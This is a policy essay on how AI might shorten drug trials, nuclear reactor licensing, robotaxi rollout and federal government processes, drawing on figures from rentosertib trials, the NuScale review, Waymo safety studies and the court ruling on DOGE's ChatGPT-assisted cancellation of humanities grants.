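Here *σ* is the standard deviation of patients' results, and *δ* is the difference between drug and placebo that the trial should detect. A trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size *δ* at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Doubling *δ* cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter.

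The Phase 2a results for rentosertib imply a *σ* of about 180 millilitres and a *δ* of about 119. The formula gives 37 patients per group, twice as many as the trial had. If the true effect is half as large, a two-group trial needs nearly 150 patients in each group, which is close to the planned size of Phase 3. A much more effective drug could therefore save most of the 26 months of recruiting. It would not by itself shorten the 52 weeks of treatment, and a smaller trial would be more likely to miss a rare harm.

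Better candidates would also fail less often. If each drug has a 40 per cent chance of passing Phase 2, a company that tries them one after another needs 2.5 attempts on average to get one through, but at 80 per cent it needs 1.25. So far AI has improved the odds mainly in Phase 1. *Redefining drug discovery* cites a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules succeeded in Phase 1, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In Phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it helps patients, only about 40 per cent of a smaller sample succeeded. The 2026 review *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several disappointments from 2023 and 2024, including a drug from Recursion Pharmaceuticals that showed limited efficacy. These drugs came from much weaker AI than exists now, and results for drugs designed in 2026 are years away.

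Researchers can also use a *surrogate measure*, something they can observe sooner than the outcomes patients care about. Lung capacity is already a surrogate for breathing comfortably and staying alive. A blood test might be faster still. In Phase 2a, the level of a protein linked to scarring fell within 12 weeks, and it fell further in patients whose lung capacity improved more. If regulators accepted such a test as proof of benefit, a year-long trial might shrink to three months. But researchers would first have to show that the test reliably predicts what happens to patients later, which takes at least one slow trial. Insilico plans to collect protein data during Phase 3, which could help shorten later trials.

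Simulation would go further by predicting a drug's effects in people well enough to make some trials unnecessary. Amodei presented this as a possibility, and it is hard to rule out given how fast AI is improving. Insilico says it already uses its own software to predict trial outcomes (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Yet its Phase 3 is a conventional trial with a placebo group, even though the company has good reason to want a shorter one. As with blood tests, regulators would need evidence from real trials before trusting a simulation to replace them.

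These proposals all reduce 1 − *f*, the share that the bottleneck formula treats as fixed. The formula correctly shows how little speeding up discovery alone helps. It can't show how much AI will eventually shorten the trials, and it would not apply to an AI that replaced the whole chain of steps with a different one.

### How the COVID-19 vaccines saved time

Governments and companies showed with COVID-19 vaccines that testing can go much faster, even without today's AI. A new vaccine typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and the fastest before COVID-19, for mumps, took about five, according to *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine*. Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after China shared the virus's genome. The first volunteer received it 63 days later, according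 to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. American regulators authorised it for emergency use that December.

Companies saved much of the time by doing steps in parallel. They combined trial phases or ran them concurrently, and overlapped some phases with animal studies. GAO, the US government's audit office, reports in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies normally avoid this because a failed trial would leave them with useless doses. The US government took on much of the risk by committing more than $18 billion to development and advance purchases (Golob, Lugogo and colleagues, *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, 2021). Regulators helped to design the trials and reviewed results as they arrived.

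The trials also measured success by counting confirmed cases of COVID-19, because using severe cases or deaths would have required many more participants. They produced results quickly because the virus was spreading fast and healthy adults could volunteer.

Golob and colleagues stress that the vaccines still went through the same stages as any other, including large Phase 3 trials with a placebo group. Regulators required at least two months of safety data before they would consider emergency authorisation, and the trials were designed to follow participants for two years. Children, pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems were among those who had to wait for further trials. Manufacturing also faced delays. One vaccine plant waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week, according to FDAnews.

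Amodei thinks the vaccines should arguably have been approved after about two months instead of nine. Given how safe they turned out to be, earlier approval would have saved many lives, but regulators would have had to decide with much less evidence.

Rentosertib could benefit from some of the same methods. If Insilico had been able to prepare Phase 3 during Phase 2a and start it immediately afterwards, and if doubling the number of sites halved the recruiting time, the schedule would be 38 months shorter, even with the 52 weeks of treatment unchanged. The whole process would be 1.4 times faster, a much larger gain than would come from designing the molecule in an afternoon. This would require more money and a greater willingness to risk it on a drug that might fail, but it would not require better AI.

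Handling every drug this way would be harder. Regulators and governments focused on the vaccines because almost everyone wanted them at once. In his 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei worried that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval process would get "jammed up". He wanted regulators to prepare for drugs whose benefits are obvious, instead of keeping rules that suit drugs with small benefits and serious side effects. Trial sites could get jammed too. For example, twenty new drugs for lung scarring would compete for the same patients even if regulators read the applications quickly.

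Approved medicines also have to reach people. Amodei pointed out that it took about a year and a half to get the COVID-19 vaccines to everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio from remote places more than 50 years after a vaccine became available. He regards polio as the hardest case and expects new cures to spread faster. He thinks regulators in rich countries find it hard to hold back a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money. He worries more about poor countries, where markets work less well and patients may not get cures that already exist.

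## Licensing and building nuclear reactors

A nuclear regulator can't test a reactor's safety by causing accidents, so it depends on calculation and written argument much more than a drug regulator, which can wait for results from patients. AI is good at both calculation and written argument, which makes reactor licensing a promising place to use it to speed up safety regulation. The nuclear regulator in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

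### From a design to a working reactor

A company chooses a design and studies the site. It then submits a safety analysis, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen, how likely they are, and how the plant would prevent or contain each one. When NRC staff don't understand or don't accept a point, they send a formal question and the company answers in writing.

The company can get a construction permit first and apply for an operating licence while it builds, or it can get a combined licence to build and operate the plant before construction starts. The NRC inspects the work and has to accept the finished plant before anyone loads fuel.

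A company can also ask the NRC to certify a design without naming a site. NuScale Power did this for a small reactor, with an application of about 12,000 pages. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NuScale spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the application, and that the NRC asked over 4,000 questions. The review took about 42 months, partly because of the paperwork and partly because NuScale redesigned some emergency cooling valves partway through, so the staff had to go back over the affected parts. The NRC approved the design, but in November 2023 NuScale and its first customer cancelled their plan to build a plant, after its estimated cost had risen sharply.

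### The order of May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules and work to fixed deadlines. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* allows at most 18 months for a final decision on building and operating a new reactor of any type. Earlier schedules were not binding. The order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can collect. Because the NRC charges applicants by the hour and gets nearly all its budget from fees, a late review would cost it money. The order also requires the NRC to cut staff and create a fast route for small reactors, according to a summary titled *Executive Order 14300*.

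The White House gave the NRC 18 months to finish the new rules (*President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing in mid-2026 (Sonal Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In October it finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order. Companies may now support a commercial application with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration and commercial reactors that could affect safety.

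This rule makes it more useful to bypass the NRC at first. *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025) reports that a related order keeps the NRC out of reactor projects on federal sites. A company can therefore build its first reactor with another department's approval, then take the results to the NRC when it wants to sell power commercially. As with Utah's prescribing pilots, the government has authorised the route around the usual regulator.

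### Drafting the application

Idaho National Laboratory (2025), a government research centre for nuclear energy, announced a project with Microsoft to draft safety reports with AI. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, tested Microsoft's software on one chapter of a safety report for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The laboratory's safety analysts thought that starting from the draft would save about half the time needed to write the chapter by hand. Nobody timed the work, although Sinha Roy and colleagues later call the saving "demonstrated".

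The software made serious mistakes. It gave the containment building's permitted leak rate as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second instead of the 5,500 in the design documents. It put the reactor's heat output at 600 megawatts, although the test facility was designed for at most 20, and described safety systems that belong to other kinds of reactor.

Better models would probably have avoided some of these errors. The software ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because the laboratory's secure government cloud had not yet approved anything much newer. The laboratory's security rules therefore kept its engineers from using stronger models that were available to the public. When Sinha Roy and colleagues gave one section of the chapter to later versions of ChatGPT and Claude, both got the leak rate right, and Claude received full marks on all four criteria.

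The Department of Energy (2026) reported a larger saving. Software from the company Everstar took one day to turn a preliminary safety analysis into 208 pages of an NRC licence application, which the department says normally takes a team four to six weeks. That would make drafting at least 20 times faster. But the department was a partner in the project, and it compared the software with a typical team, not with one doing the same job.

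The one-day figure also excludes corrections. An expert who reviewed the pages thought they were typical of a "Revision 0", or first version, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The software had trouble telling safety limits from normal operating ranges, a distinction operators rely on to know when to shut a reactor down.

Both trials used a made-up reactor. Idaho and Microsoft have also planned pilots on real licences, including a renewal for a small teaching reactor at Idaho State University, according to slides they presented to the NRC.

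### AI on both sides of the review

The NRC has an internal AI tool, SimplifAI. The agency planned to use AI in 2026 to help check whether applications are complete, and to try out AI agents, according to an NRC presentation. Basia Sall, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, said in June that AI was already shortening reviews, as Graham (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

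Sall was describing her own agency's work, and the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of the new deadlines. The NRC had also become faster without AI. Dave and colleagues cite process improvements that cut staff hours by 35 per cent and schedules by 40 per cent for licence changes at operating reactors.

If only the company uses AI, the NRC may simply have more to review. Dave and colleagues, of Argonne and Idaho national laboratories, propose that AI agents for the company and the NRC exchange questions and answers directly. The system would record every message, and a person would have to sign anything legally binding.

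They tried this in a mock review of software that monitors reactor equipment. The agents settled two rounds of technical questions in under two minutes, whereas a formal question now takes 60 to 90 days. In another exchange, the NRC's agent asked for test results, and the company's agent replied that the reports were unfinished and had not passed an independent quality check. The NRC's agent then drafted a formal question for a person to approve. Engineers would have had to finish the reports and get them checked before anyone could answer it.

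Dave and colleagues estimate that a 42-month review would take 21 months if each side used AI separately, and 15 if the agents communicated directly. These figures come from a model, in which the most novel questions determine the total. With direct communication, the number of days for those questions is:

(15 + 84 + 5) + 6·(15 + 7 + 5) = 266

The first bracket covers 252 questions that the two sides can work on at the same time. Physics simulations take 15 days, specialists need 84 days to review the answers at three a day, and sending documents between the organisations takes five days. The second bracket covers questions that depend on earlier answers, in chains of six. Each question in a chain takes another 15 days of simulation, seven days of human review and five days for sending documents. Together the brackets come to 266 days, or about nine months, and six months of preparation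 before the application bring the total to about 15 months.

Human review takes 126 of the 266 days and simulation takes 105. Drafting adds no time, because an agent can write its answer in six hours while the simulation is still running. In this model, faster drafting would therefore save no time, but an AI could save months if it ran the simulations faster or if the NRC trusted it to review the answers.

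The estimated fall from 42 months to 21 is less convincing than the fall from 21 to 15, because the equations cover only the two versions with AI and leave out interruptions such as NuScale's redesign, which can lengthen a real review. The cost estimate covers only the work of resolving questions. In the middle scenario, direct communication cuts that cost from $89 million to $28 million, and the saving of $61 million is about an eighth of what NuScale spent on its application.

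### What a safety analysis is for

*Fission for Algorithms*, by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that these projects misunderstand licensing. The documents exist because the people responsible for a reactor must understand and control its risks. When engineers work out what happens if a pump fails, they may discover a weak point, compare several remedies and change the design. If software wrote the same pages, the NRC could receive a correct document from a company whose engineers had never done this thinking.

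Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that language models are too inaccurate for work where a tiny error can be catastrophic. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls on the government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting altogether.

The argument about accuracy is becoming weaker. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model of the time correctly answered fewer than half of the factual questions. Both models are now old, and the test did not give them documents to work from, whereas licensing software does. The argument about understanding is stronger, because it would still apply if AI never made a mistake.

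Supporters reply that experts remain in charge. The Department of Energy says that in its approach, experts design, AI speeds up the work and experts validate it. It adds that Everstar's software found gaps in the source documents, which could help engineers understand a design better. In that trial, people had already done the underlying analysis, and the software mostly reorganised it for a different agency. Guerra and Khlaaf's objection is weak against that kind of work, but it would be much stronger if AI began deciding which accidents to analyse.

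The team that produced the draft in the Idaho test included no nuclear safety specialists. Supporters could argue that this shows AI can free scarce experts to focus on the review. Guerra and Khlaaf could answer that people without the right training were writing a safety document.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how carefully experts check the drafts. An engineer who receives 208 finished pages may skim them, and so think less about the analysis than one who spent a month writing it. At the software company that doubled its code changes, people ended up reviewing a smaller share of them. The NRC faces similar pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reports that the agency expects a big increase in applications and calls on it to improve how it assesses its staffing needs, while the 2025 order demands faster decisions and fewer staff. The NRC could guard against careless checking by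 questioning a company's engineers in person, without their documents, to find out whether they understand the analysis they have signed.

### If licensing took no time at all

Georgia Power and its partners applied for a combined licence for two large reactors, Vogtle units 3 and 4, in March 2008. The NRC issued it in February 2012. Unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023 and unit 4 in April 2024.

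In a newer project, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, plans to build a small reactor at Clinch River. The utility applied for a construction permit in May 2025, and the NRC accepted the application for review that July, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Modular Reactor Racing Form* (2026). The table shows an illustrative schedule in which the permit takes the 18 months that the order allows and the reactor starts at the end of 2032, since the utility has aimed for the early 2030s.

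| | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 | Clinch River (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to licence or permit (months) | 47 | 47 | 18 |
| Licence or permit to operation (months) | 137 | 146 | 73 |
| Total (months) | 184 | 193 | 91 |
| Share left if the first step took no time | 74% | 76% | 80% |

If the NRC had licensed Vogtle 3 on the day it received the application, the project would still have taken 184 − 47 = 137 months, or more than eleven years. By the bottleneck formula used for drug trials, that is only 1.3 times as fast. Saving the 27 months that Dave and colleagues hope for would have reduced the total to 157 months, or about thirteen years.

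The subtraction is only approximate. Instant approval might have saved less than 47 months at Vogtle, because contractors prepared the site before the licence arrived. But regulation also continues during construction. A company needs permission for some departures from the licensed design, and Clinch River will need a separate operating licence. Licensing therefore takes up some of the time after the first approval, and AI might shorten that time too.

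Unit 3 at Vogtle opened about seven years late, and much of the delay had little to do with the NRC's paperwork. Contractors started building before the detailed design was complete and had to redo faulty work, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. Sinha Roy and colleagues cite research in which detailed digital models of a project reduced schedule delays by about 20 per cent. A similar reduction at Vogtle would have saved nearly a year and a half, but unit 3 would still have taken about ten years from licence to operation.

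Faster licensing would matter more for reactors that are quick to build, as many developers of small reactors promise theirs will be. If a company could install a factory-made reactor in two years, an 18-month review would take up 43 per cent of the total time.

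## Driverless taxis

A taxi company can start with a few driverless cars in one suburb and add more as it learns, whereas a nuclear reactor can't be opened in stages. Google began developing driverless cars in 2009, so they provide the longest record of a capable AI system entering work where mistakes can kill. Most of the American record comes from Waymo, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns.

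### From one project to 15 cities

Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project. Its driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin, on a limited scale, in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. By late October 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American cities, as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

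The table shows how far Waymo's cars drove with no human driver.

| Period | Driverless miles (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.3 |
| 2022 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 9.1 |
| 2024 | 40 |
| 2025 | about 121 |
| First half of 2026 | about 92 |

The figures up to 2024 are those that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS. The later ones are differences between running totals given in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) and on Waymo's safety page. They cover only the four cities named above.

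Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The research firm Sacra puts them at 450,000 in December 2025 and more than 500,000 in early November 2026, when Waymo had about 4,000 cars.

Waymo's growth seems to have slowed this year. eWeek calculated that the company could have reached a million weekly rides by early 2026 at its earlier growth rate. In February it served six metropolitan areas and planned to enter more than 20 new cities during the year. By late October it had added about nine.

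Baidu, the Chinese search company, won permission in August 2022 to run taxis with nobody inside except passengers in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. In October 2025 it reported 250,000 driverless rides a week, six months after Waymo reached that number. The two companies expanded at nearly the same time under very different governments, which suggests that the state of the technology affected the timing more than American regulation did. The evidence is weak, though, because Chinese officials also limited the taxis to small zones at first.

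### When the cars became good enough

For the first eleven years, the main obstacle was that the cars could not drive safely without a person ready to take over. A car that drives well almost all the time still needs a driver for the situations it can't handle. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd found that Google's cars crashed 64 per cent less often than human drivers, but those cars had test drivers who could take over, so its result doesn't show how safe they would have been on their own. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona even with a test driver on board.

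The Phoenix service shows that by 2020 the technology was good enough for some streets. Dense cities took longer. Waymo drove only 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022, then 2.5 million in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024. The *adoption lag* so far is three to six years, depending on the city, if counted from when the technology became usable, and 17 years if counted from the start of Google's project.

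Driverless taxis are still a tiny part of traffic, so the lag isn't over. In 2024 people drove about 2,100 miles on ordinary streets in and around Waymo's four cities for every mile that Waymo drove there. If people drove as much in 2025, the ratio fell to about 700 to one.

### Comparing the cars with human drivers

The best independent evidence on safety is the study by Teoh and colleagues. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the federal government, including minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

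Those cars had driven 50 million miles, which gives a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The rate of crashes that injured someone was 81 per cent lower.

Waymo's crash rate was still lower than the human rate after accounting for which cities it drove in. At the human crash rate in each city, its mileage would have produced about 192 crashes instead of 64. Its rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, and a rough calculation puts the reduction anywhere between 4 and 58 per cent. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

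None of Waymo's crashes in the study killed anyone. This is weak evidence, because human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

The comparison leaves out several things:

- It excludes freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a person.
- The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.
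- Human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a car can beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person.
- Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could get hurt.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers every American operator of driverless cars, measured the effect of empty cars on injury rates. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes compared and 66 per cent of those with human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

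Waymo's own figures cover more driving and are more favourable. Waymo reports that its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles to June 2026, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

These percentages depend heavily on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use about 1.3. Waymo adjusts for unreported injury crashes, but this would raise 1.3 only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from another adjustment, which gives more weight to the busy streets where Waymo's cars spend most of their time. That adjustment is reasonable in principle, but the choice of rate matters because Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is a tenth of the human rate it uses and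 about half the rate Teoh and colleagues use.

Insurance claims provide a separate check, since they don't require anyone to judge which crashes the police would have heard about. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. So Waymo's cars are fairly clearly safer than the average driver on the city streets they use, though the size of the difference is much less certain.

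Crash figures also leave out harm that involves no collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today. Such incidents rarely appear in the federal data.

### New fleets instead of converted taxi firms

Waymo built its own fleet instead of selling its software to taxi firms, and it takes bookings through its own app, or through Uber in Austin and Atlanta. This commercial *bypass* of the existing taxi business spared Waymo the slow work of changing other companies' habits, contracts and staff. Start-ups designed around coding agents have the same advantage over older software companies.

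A taxi company can't bypass the government that controls the roads. In California, Waymo needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to drive and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Cities have much less say. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand in San Francisco over the objections of city officials, who complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines.

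Other places have been more restrictive. In August 2025, New York City gave Waymo its first permit, which allowed up to eight test cars with a trained person at the wheel. State law required the company to keep that person there, however well the cars drove.

### How Cruise lost its permission

Cruise, which General Motors owned, lost its permission less than three months after the commission's vote. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

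California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting a crash in which one of them had dragged a pedestrian. According to the DMV, the company had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Within days it stopped driverless operations nationwide, including in states that had not suspended it. Federal regulators later penalised the company for failing to report the crash fully, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business.

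Cruise may have been less safe than Waymo anyway. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo. But Cruise did not publish comparable mileage, so outsiders could not calculate its crash rate.

Cruise's handling of the crash probably mattered as much as the crash. Waymo kept operating after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened a case. The comparison is imperfect because the injuries in the Cruise crash were much more serious. Still, a regulator that relies on companies' own reports has little reason to keep trusting a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash.

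### California's freeway ban

In August 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission expanded Waymo's approved service area from five counties to 18 (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But on 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the incidents behind the ban. Three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. Another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo emphasised that the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions. But three cars made the same mistake, which illustrates the risk that cars running copies of the same software will share its faults.

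Because software can be copied, Waymo can also update every car within days, but showing that the change works may take much longer. Waymo sent out an update on 6 November to reduce such errors, according to AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026). The DMV imposed the ban five days later because earlier corrections had not stopped the problem. It will keep the restriction until Waymo corrects the faults, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

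Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states, although the order applies only to California. It had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California halt was its second on the state's freeways in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

### Opposition from unions and the public

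Taxi and delivery drivers have reason to oppose cars that could replace them. In 2025 the Teamsters, a large American transport union, backed a proposal in Boston to require a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle. Such a rule would remove most of the savings from driverless taxis, however safe they were. It would also give the union's members some protection while the technology improves, which is a legitimate aim but separate from safety.

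Some opposition is more direct. A crowd in San Francisco burned a Waymo car in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. According to an analysis Hubbard cites, the Los Angeles protests held down ridership until September 2025.

Opposition has delayed driverless taxis in California much less than the cars' mistakes have, partly because state agencies make the main decisions. Opponents can have more influence where elected councils or legislatures must first change the law. If Waymo's cars caused a serious accident, people who now only dislike them might demand a ban.

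### Cars, depots and remote helpers

Although software can be copied at once, the cars that run it have to be built. Waymo plans to grow its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), which means adding more than 1,100 a month. Its interim target is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Sacra still counted about 4,000 in early November, so Waymo would have had to double its fleet in eight weeks to meet that target.

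Waymo has not been short of money so far. It raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, according to Hong. But the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, so growth depends on investors who are willing to wait for a profit.

Each car also needs somewhere to charge and people to clean and repair it. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo has handed much of this depot work to Uber. Elsewhere, Waymo has to find sites and staff for each new city.

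The cars need human help on the road too. In California, remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about once every 206 miles. Hubbard notes that this rate was unchanged from the previous quarter. Unless it falls, five times as much driving will require about five times as much help. Better AI could lower the rate directly, but it would do little to speed up building a depot.

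In California, however, a shortage of cars does not seem to have limited rides in 2026. The fleet kept growing during the summer while rides fell, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41 to 48 per cent. The fall in rides coincided with the year's first halt to freeway service. In September, after Waymo returned to the freeways, weekly rides in the state reached a record of about 357,000, but this was only 8 per cent above April's level. Demand may also be growing more slowly than the fleet.

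### Caution or missing ability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that caution and learning on the road determined how fast driverless cars spread. The opposing view is that the cars weren't good enough for most of this time and spread quickly once they were.

Growth since 2024 supports the opposing reading for city streets. Waymo's driverless mileage tripled in 2025. The company added about one city a year between 2022 and 2024, then about nine in nine months. If it had needed to learn each city from the beginning, it would have continued at the earlier pace. Waymo still maps each new city and tests its cars on public roads there, but most of what they learned in Phoenix and San Francisco evidently works elsewhere.

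Freeways fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. Waymo offered freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, five years after its Phoenix service opened, and has since had to suspend them twice. Years of driving on city streets did not prepare the cars well enough for closed lanes at high speed. Waymo's slower growth in 2026 also suggests that a good product can't expand as fast as its owner would like, although growth of this size would still be remarkable for most transport companies.

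The two readings are also more similar than they seem, because Waymo's cars acquired much of their ability by driving. Waymo's history can't show whether a more capable AI could have acquired that ability without years on the road. If a newcomer used a much stronger general model to launch a safe driverless service within a year or two, that would be good evidence that it could.

Even that newcomer would need time to show that its cars were safe. In the comparison by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers had one fatal crash about every 45 million miles. By the rule of thumb used for Utah's prescribing pilots, a company would have to drive three times that distance, or about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash to show with reasonable confidence that its rate was no worse. Driving that far would have taken Waymo more than three years at its 2024 pace, but would take about nine months at its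 early 2026 pace. A large fleet can collect the evidence quickly, but a regulator has to allow that fleet on the road before having the evidence.

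## AI inside the United States government

Officials who want to use AI inside government are in a stronger position than Waymo, which needs a state's permission before its cars can carry anyone. Officials already hold some public authority and can often choose their own tools. In 2025 and 2026, officials in the Trump administration used AI to help cancel grants. They also tried to use it to repeal old rules and draft new ones far faster than the usual procedures allow.

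Much of this began with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that also wanted to rewrite Social Security's software. President Trump created it by executive order on his first day back in office, and by November 2025 it no longer existed as a central organisation.

### Access to the Treasury's payment systems

An AI agent can't integrate itself into an organisation without access to the organisation's systems, and a large company may take months to grant that. Trump shortened the wait for DOGE's staff by ordering agency heads to give them full and prompt access to all unclassified records and software.

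GAO's audit *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) describes DOGE's access to payment systems at the Treasury bureau that processes most federal payments. One DOGE employee, who stayed for just over two weeks, could view, copy and print data from three of the systems. The bureau also mistakenly let the employee create, change and delete data in one of them for a brief period. GAO found no evidence that the employee did so. But the bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls the auditors checked, and the employee sent unencrypted payment information to DOGE staff at another agency.

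The *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026) says that information may have exposed personal details of more than 350 people. A second DOGE employee had no login but could ask the bureau's staff to show any payment data. The bureau could not later list what that employee had seen. The Treasury's inspector general confirmed the auditors' findings in June 2026.

Humans got this access, but an AI agent doing the same work would need similar permissions. The episode shows that a president can shorten this part of the adoption lag from months to days, and that some of the delay had been protecting people's data. DOGE had access within weeks, but the audit appeared 15 months after the order.

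In February 2025 a federal judge in New York temporarily barred DOGE from the Treasury's payment systems, but in June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued.

### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

The clearest legal test of an AI-assisted bypass involved grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and writing. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of these grants, worth over $100 million. DOGE staff had been looking for projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the administration opposed. According to CBS News, they admitted they had not examined the applications, and they used ChatGPT to help write reasons for the cancellations. PBS reports that officials using ChatGPT labelled *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of fiction by Jewish writers from the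 Soviet Union, as DEI.

The usual procedure is much slower. Panels of experts read each proposal, staff make recommendations, and a council made up of the chairperson and 26 private citizens reviews them before the chairperson decides. Congress also set out what the chairperson may do if a grantee fails to deliver, but it did not include a change of political priorities as a reason to act against a grantee.

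Grantees and scholarly associations sued and won in May 2026. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the grant cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had made them without legal authority. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to PBS.

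A better model might have labelled the anthology correctly, but that would not have changed the outcome of the case, because DOGE lacked the authority to cancel grants and was searching for disfavoured viewpoints.

However, the bypass worked for 13 months. Some scholars had taken unpaid leave because their grants required it, and they lost the income. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. Officials who act first and defend themselves later can therefore get much of what they want even if they lose in court.

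### How a federal rule becomes law

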